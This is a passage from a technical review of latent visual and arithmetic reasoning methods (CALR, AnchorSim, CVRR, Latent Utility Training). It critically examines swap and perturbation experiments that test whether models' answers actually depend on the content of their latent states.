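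Decoding CALR's latent states recovered 74% of the problem's arithmetic steps, but only 7% of the steps from another problem. RoT's states yielded 1% of the problem's steps, though this result is hard to interpret because RoT's targets came from a different vision encoder. CALR's result also calls for some caution, because CALR trained on the same decoder used in the test, and such decoders can fill in text from context. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the first DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy fell from about 90% to 20% when they altered the text so that language cues no longer helped. The 7% control rules out generic guesses, but the decoder may still have done some of the arithmetic itself, as SIM-CoT's decoder could.

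### A stored answer or a working step

The swaps can't show whether CALR computes with its intermediate results or just stores the answer next to them, so Wei and colleagues tested this with pairs of problems that have the same answer but different first results. Suppose Mia's problem is paired with one in which 5 notebooks cost 15 dollars and the customer pays 23, so the change is again 8. The researchers replace the second block of Mia's latent states with the one from the other problem, and the generator produces the third and fourth blocks again. If the generator uses the 15, the new answer should be 20 − 15 = 5, which is the answer to neither problem.

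The expected answer appeared in 75% of cases in one set of 120 problems and 80% in another, even though the reader still received Mia's original first two blocks. When the replaced problem had the same first result but a different answer, the model kept the original answer in 87.5% and 82.5% of cases, so the block did not simply pass on a finished answer. This is strong evidence that the generator uses intermediate results in earlier latent states to compute later ones.

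When the researchers changed the second block only in the reader's input and left the later blocks alone, the expected answer appeared in 0.8% of cases. The reader apparently takes the result from the later blocks rather than redoing the subtraction, so an intermediate step affects the answer mainly through the latent states that follow it.

As in the rotation puzzles, most of CALR's remaining errors arise in the generator. The frozen reader scores 96.7% with reference latents but 62.5% with generated ones.

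### What the method costs

At inference, CALR needs neither images nor DeepSeek-OCR2 and produces its 32 latent states in four passes. Wei and colleagues report no timings for CALR. RoT generates the same number of states one by one and cut the average time per GSM-Hard problem from 8.55 seconds to 1.84, so a similar speedup for CALR is plausible.

Training takes much more compute. CALR requires written solutions for all its training problems and a resampler trained on about 1.2 million of them. The reader then makes two passes through 385,000 problems and the generator makes six, with gradients running through two frozen models. Wei and colleagues used eight H200 GPUs. Training RoT with only three passes through a dataset of that size took 56 hours on a single smaller GPU, compared with 37 for written reasoning.

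## How AnchorSim and CVRR make the answer depend on latent states

CALR hides the question from the reader during training so that the reader can't use it to answer without the latent states. A vision-language model can also avoid using the latent states by answering directly from the image. AnchorSim discourages this with a loss that penalises agreement between the model's predictions with and without the latent states. CVRR instead changes the architecture so that information from the image can reach the answer only through the latent state.

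### Perturbing latents and text in four models

Luo and colleagues first tested four models with visual latent states: Mirage, SkiLa, CoVT and Monet. They recorded each model's responses to 100 problems. The responses contained both written reasoning and blocks of latent states. They then altered either the text or the latents and measured the probability the model still assigned to its original answer. To alter the latents, they removed the blocks, replaced them with blocks from another problem, or shuffled the blocks within a response. In most cases, altering the text lowered the answer's probability more than altering the latents did.

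The test can miss some uses of the latents because it leaves in place everything the model wrote after them. Suppose a latent state led the model to write that the cyclist's helmet is red. Dropping that state leaves those words in place, so the answer hardly changes even though the latent state determined it. Luo and colleagues kept the closing sentence, which often states the answer, when they dropped text from every model except Monet. For Monet they removed all the text, which probably exaggerates how much it relies on its reasoning.

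They also plotted each answer's log-probability after a change against its log-probability before it, and fitted a straight line. They read a slope near 1 as a sign that the change had little effect. These are the slopes for Mirage:

| Change | Latents altered | Text altered |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Swapped | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Shuffled | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The slope can be near 1 even when a swap has a large effect. If a swap lowers every answer's log-probability by 2, each answer becomes about seven times less likely, but the points still lie on a line with a slope of 1. The slopes are therefore weak evidence about the effect of swaps, and they barely differ between text and latents in that test. Dropping and shuffling show a clearer difference between the two, though for Mirage those tests used only the 39 responses with at least two latent blocks.

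### A loss that rewards a difference

Text losses can't distinguish a model that uses its latent states from one that bypasses them, so AnchorSim adds a loss that can. At each token of the written reasoning, the model makes two predictions. One uses the full context C, made up of the image, the question, and the text and latent states so far. The other uses C̃, the same context with the latent states masked. The loss is

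L_anchor = −JSD(p(· | C), sg[p(· | C̃)]).

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. It is zero when the predictions are identical and can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69. As in CODI's loss, sg marks a stop gradient. Here it prevents the optimiser from widening the gap by directly making the masked prediction worse.

Latents can change the model's prediction a lot without improving it. Suppose that in Mia's problem the model gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "12" a probability of 0.4 when its latents are masked. If the latents raise "8" to 0.9, the divergence is 0.06. If they lower it to 0.1, the divergence is 0.15, so L_anchor alone would favour the wrong answer, "12".

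A second loss supplies the direction. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student that keeps 99% of its old weights at each step. It receives the same context and latent states as the student, plus the correct answer a, and the student learns to match its predictions:

L_distill = JSD(p_T(· | C, a), p(· | C)).

The full objective is L_distill + λL_anchor. If the teacher gives "8" a probability of 0.95, the student's divergence from the teacher is 0.005 in the first case and 0.43 in the second. The wrong answer would then have the lower total loss only if λ were above about 5.

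The formula masks only the latent states in the second pass, but Luo and colleagues write in their introduction that this pass masks visual inputs too. If training also masked the image, the model could satisfy the loss by relying on the image while still ignoring its latent states.

### AnchorSim's results

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. The first follows Mirage and teaches the model to alternate between text and latent states, and the second trains it with the AnchorSim objective for one epoch. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 48.9% to 59.7% in the first stage and to 62.4% in the second. About 9 of the 11 points gained in the first stage come from two benchmarks, maze planning and step-by-step image editing, whose datasets also supplied training examples.

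The relevant gain for AnchorSim is thus 2.7 points, which includes the effects of the answer-informed teacher and another epoch of training. In an ablation on three benchmarks, the teacher's loss alone improved accuracy, and adding L_anchor improved it further on all three. The largest further gain was 4.2 points, or eight questions, on V∗Bench. AnchorSim uses the extra passes only in training, so it is no slower than the first-stage model when answering questions.

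Luo and colleagues then repeated the perturbation test. AnchorSim reduced the gap between the slopes for latents and text by 61% when they dropped blocks and by 44% when they shuffled them. The first result is close to a check that training worked, since L_anchor penalises masking the latents. Under swapping, the slopes were near 1 before and after training. The researchers explain that swaps lowered the log-probabilities almost uniformly, which changes the height of the line but not its slope.

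Another test avoids the problem of leftover text. The researchers altered either the first latent block or the text after it, then had the model regenerate the rest of its response. Altering the latents changed 15% to 17% of the first-stage model's answers and did not lower its accuracy. With AnchorSim, it changed 29% to 37% of answers and lowered accuracy from 60% by up to 9 points. Altering the text had similar effects on both models. This test gives better evidence that AnchorSim's latents affect the answer than the slopes do, and the result holds whether the latents are swapped or masked.

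### Dependence without correct use

Much of this influence did not help the model answer correctly. If a change affects 37 of 100 answers and lowers accuracy by 9 points, at most 23 answers can have gone from right to wrong. The other 14 or more were wrong to begin with, and some of them became right. Luo and colleagues don't report whether answers moved towards the answer to the problem that supplied the swapped latents. This would help show whether the model was using the latents' content or was only disturbed by the swap.

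The loss can reward a model for depending on latent states without using their content. Like the first of CALR's two requirements, it only compares having latent states with having none, so a model like RoT, which works equally well with another problem's states, would score well on it. The latents could also act as a control signal that switches the model into a more accurate mode, much as Guo and colleagues found for the marker tokens around latent blocks. The teacher doesn't rule this out, because it already has the answer and can write good reasoning without using the latents. A loss that compared having the problem's own latents with having another problem's would reward dependence on content more directly.

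Rewarding a difference can go wrong, as an earlier method shows. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train vision-language models to make different predictions when most of the image was masked. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which has no upper limit. As *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) points out about a similar objective, a model can drive this divergence towards infinity by favouring outputs to which the other distribution gives almost no probability. A 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 47.9% to 49.9% when the difference had a weight of 0.02, but fell to 34.4% at 0.04. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at 0.02 and began to insert unrelated words into its reasoning. Penalising high entropy, or uncertainty, in both predictions prevented this collapse,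 but did not prevent the smaller model's drop in accuracy at 0.04.

AnchorSim's bounded divergence limits how much it can gain this way. But Wang and colleagues also found that masking the whole image worked worse than masking 60% to 80% of it. They suggest that comparing against a fully masked image teaches the model to attend to the image regardless of what it shows. AnchorSim's masked pass removes the latent states completely, so it may have the same weakness.

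Xiao and colleagues tested for correct use more directly in their model, which learns from a visual loss on its own latent states. In the earlier swaps between two versions of an image, its answers often followed the inserted latents. When the latents came from an unrelated image, the share of answers matching them rose by only 0.2 points, so the effect was specific to the latents' content. The researchers also asked models the same question about an image and then about an edited copy. Their model answered both correctly in 70% of the 1,727 pairs where the answer should change, compared with 52% for a model without latent states and 6% for LVR. It changed its answer in only 6% of the pairs where the answer should have stayed the same, half the rate of the model without latents. The first exchange remained in context, so LVR may partly have been repeating its earlier answer. Because this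 test changes the image rather than the latents, it establishes correct use only when combined with the swaps.

### CVRR's single route from the image

*Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* introduces CVRR (causal visual recurrent reasoning). CVRR relies on the question coming after the image, which lets the hidden states of the question's tokens take in visual information as they pass through the network. To measure how much they take in, the researchers stopped Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not been trained for the task, partway through its layers and gave the remaining layers only the question's hidden states. The model scored 75.4% on V∗Bench, compared with 75.9% when they also kept the image's hidden states. It scored 35.6% when the question's hidden states came from a run without the image.

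CVRR uses these question states as its latent state, so it has one latent vector for each question token. LVR instead generates new vectors after the question.

The image and question pass through the first 21 layers as usual, producing the initial question state h₁ and a set of image vectors v. The researchers chose this cutoff by swapping image activations between pairs of examples, layer by layer, to find where the image's influence on the answer begins to decline.

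Layer 21, with a small set of added weights, then updates the question state three times while v stays fixed:

hₜ = ½hₜ₋₁ + ½f(hₜ₋₁, v), for t = 2, 3, 4.

At each update, the question's tokens can attend to the image again. In the helmet example, the question state might not distinguish between two cyclists after the first pass, and in a later update the tokens could attend again to the right one.

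Finally, the model discards v and every cached key and value that depends on the image. The remaining layers receive h₄ and produce the answer. In the lower layers, the words of the answer still need a cache to attend to, so CVRR makes one by running the model on the question alone. The image can therefore affect the answer only through h₄.

Training uses only the cross-entropy on the answer, with no target for the latent state, so the criterion is purely functional. Training changes 2.9 million of about 8.3 billion weights and leaves the layers that read h₄ frozen. A functional criterion is usually weakened by information that reaches the answer without passing through the latent state, but here visual information, at least, cannot bypass it.

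### The comparison with earlier systems

The researchers also retrained six earlier systems, including LVR, Monet and SkiLa, with the same restriction on what the model could use when answering. Each system kept its own way of producing latent states and its own losses. In the MMVP column, a pair of similar images counts as correct only if the model answers correctly for both.

| Model | V∗Bench | MMVP pairs | BLINK | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
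|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unrestricted | 79.6% | 47.3% | 55.0% | 50.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, unrestricted | 80.6% | 52.0% | 53.0% | 44.7% |
| CVRR | 81.2% | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.7% |
| Six earlier systems, restricted | 35.6–39.8% | 0.0–2.7% | 33.7–38.8% | 15.6–33.1% |

CVRR does about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, so the restriction reduces its performance little. The earlier systems perform almost as if they had no access to the image. On V∗Bench, they score about the same as the model did with question states from a run without the image. MMVP pairs generally ask the same question about two images with different answers. A model without access to the images would give the same answer twice and get almost no pairs right.

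This comparison is fair as a test of whether those systems still work when their new latent states are the only source of visual information. It is much less fair as a comparison of ways to reason, because CVRR starts from question states that already contain most of what the model needs from the image. In the earlier systems, those same question states are part of the bypass that the restriction removes. CVRR's own ablations show how much the starting point matters:

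| Variant | V∗Bench | MMVP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full CVRR | 81.2% | 52.7% |
| No updates, answer from h₁ | 75.4% | 22.7% |
| Updates with the original layer, no training | 76.4% | 32.7% |
| Trained updates that can't read the image | 69.1% | 18.0% |
| Text-only starting state, updates can read the image | 37.2% | 2.0% |

When its starting state was computed without the image, CVRR did no better than the earlier systems, even though it had access to the image at every update. The gap of more than 40 points therefore comes mostly from the starting state. The format of the earlier systems' latent states may also have been a problem. In the test of the partly run model, adding raw visual features to text-only question states left accuracy at 35.6%, so the later layers apparently couldn't use such features. LVR trains its latent states to match features of this kind.

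In the ablations, accuracy on V∗Bench falls by 12.0 points when the updates can't re-read the image. The full method scores 5.8 points (11 questions) higher than a version with no updates, which answers directly from h₁. Updates without visual input therefore do worse than no updates, and this harm accounts for about half of the drop. On MMVP pairs, the full method gains 30 points over the version without updates. Part of the improvement on both benchmarks comes from training, which that version did not receive.

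Even the gain on MMVP may not represent reasoning beyond what the original model does. An ordinary vision-language model keeps using the image in its later layers, which CVRR prevents. The updates bring performance back to roughly the level of ordinary fine-tuning, so they may mainly compensate for this restriction. There is also no clear evidence that more updates help. Models trained to run through the state h₆ or h₈ scored 78.5% and 80.1% on V∗Bench, respectively, but each score comes from a single training run.

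### Dependence by design and by training

Replacing CVRR's final state with one from an example with a different answer reduced accuracy on V∗Bench from 81.2% to 14.0%. This drop confirms that CVRR's code removes the other routes to the answer as intended, whereas a similar drop in AnchorSim would be evidence of what the model had learned.

The same applies to a more careful swap on MMVP. The researchers kept the question the same and inserted the final state from the other image in the pair, and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 26.7%. They present this as evidence that the answer depends on the state's visual content and not just on the state being intact. But after the swap, the answering layers receive exactly what they would in a normal run on the other image, so the model must give its usual answer for that image. Where the two images have opposite answers, its accuracy must be 100% minus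 73.3%, or 26.7%.

One experiment is more informative about what CVRR's updates learned. The researchers combined the question state from one image with the image vectors from another. Correct image vectors moved wrong question states towards the right answer, and incorrect vectors did the reverse. Each effect was 14.8 points, and blocking attention from the question to the image nearly eliminated both. Because the design makes the image available to the updates but doesn't force them to use it, these results are evidence that CVRR learned to use it.

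They also claim that successive updates read different parts of the image. When one region was blocked at a time, the influence maps for consecutive updates had a cosine similarity of only about 0.36. However, the average effect of blocking a region was too small to distinguish from zero, so noise could account for much of the difference between maps.

Results for other base models show why making the answer depend on a latent state doesn't guarantee that the state is useful. With InternVL3-9B, CVRR scored 75.9%, and swapping states lowered this by 57.1 points. With Gemma-3-4B, it scored 40.3%, and swapping lowered this by only 7.3 points. In both models, visual information can reach the answer only through the latent state, so the researchers' conclusion that reliance on the state varies between models doesn't explain the difference well. A better explanation is that Gemma's state contained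 little visual information that led to correct answers, so replacing it could not lower accuracy much.

AnchorSim has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It leaves the image available, so the model can still answer when its latents are poor, but nothing guarantees that the model will use them. CALR falls between the two because it withholds the question in training and then restores it. Its answers still depended on the latents' content afterward, which shows that a restriction can have an effect after it ends.

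### Latent Utility Training

That effect doesn't always last. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced Latent Utility Training in *LUT*. The method starts with a teacher whose question and answer tokens can't attend to the image, so its latent states have to carry the visual information. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each set of latent states by how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer compared with random vectors of the same length. Kang and colleagues discard the lowest-scoring 6.5% and train a student to match the rest by cosine similarity at every layer, alongside a loss on the answer. The student can attend to the image throughout.

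Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers in the right format and gives larger updates to the latent states that the answer attends to most. The reward doesn't measure whether the answer depends on the latent states, and the tests of CALR showed that attention can be a misleading measure of that dependence.

The finished model averaged 69.96% on four visual benchmarks. When Kang and colleagues stopped the answer from attending to the latent states, the average fell to 68.15%. This 1.81-point drop suggests that the states contribute only a little, but the test doesn't distinguish the effect of their content from the effect of their presence. A model without latent states, trained on the same data with ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, averaged 68.88%.

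Matching the teacher's states made a larger difference during training. Before reinforcement learning, the student averaged 68.45% with the matching loss and 65.96% without it. The loss may have helped partly by changing the shared weights, as Zhang and colleagues proposed for LVR, though here the change improved accuracy. Unlike in CALR, the student never had to answer without the direct route, and it learned to rely only slightly on its latent states.
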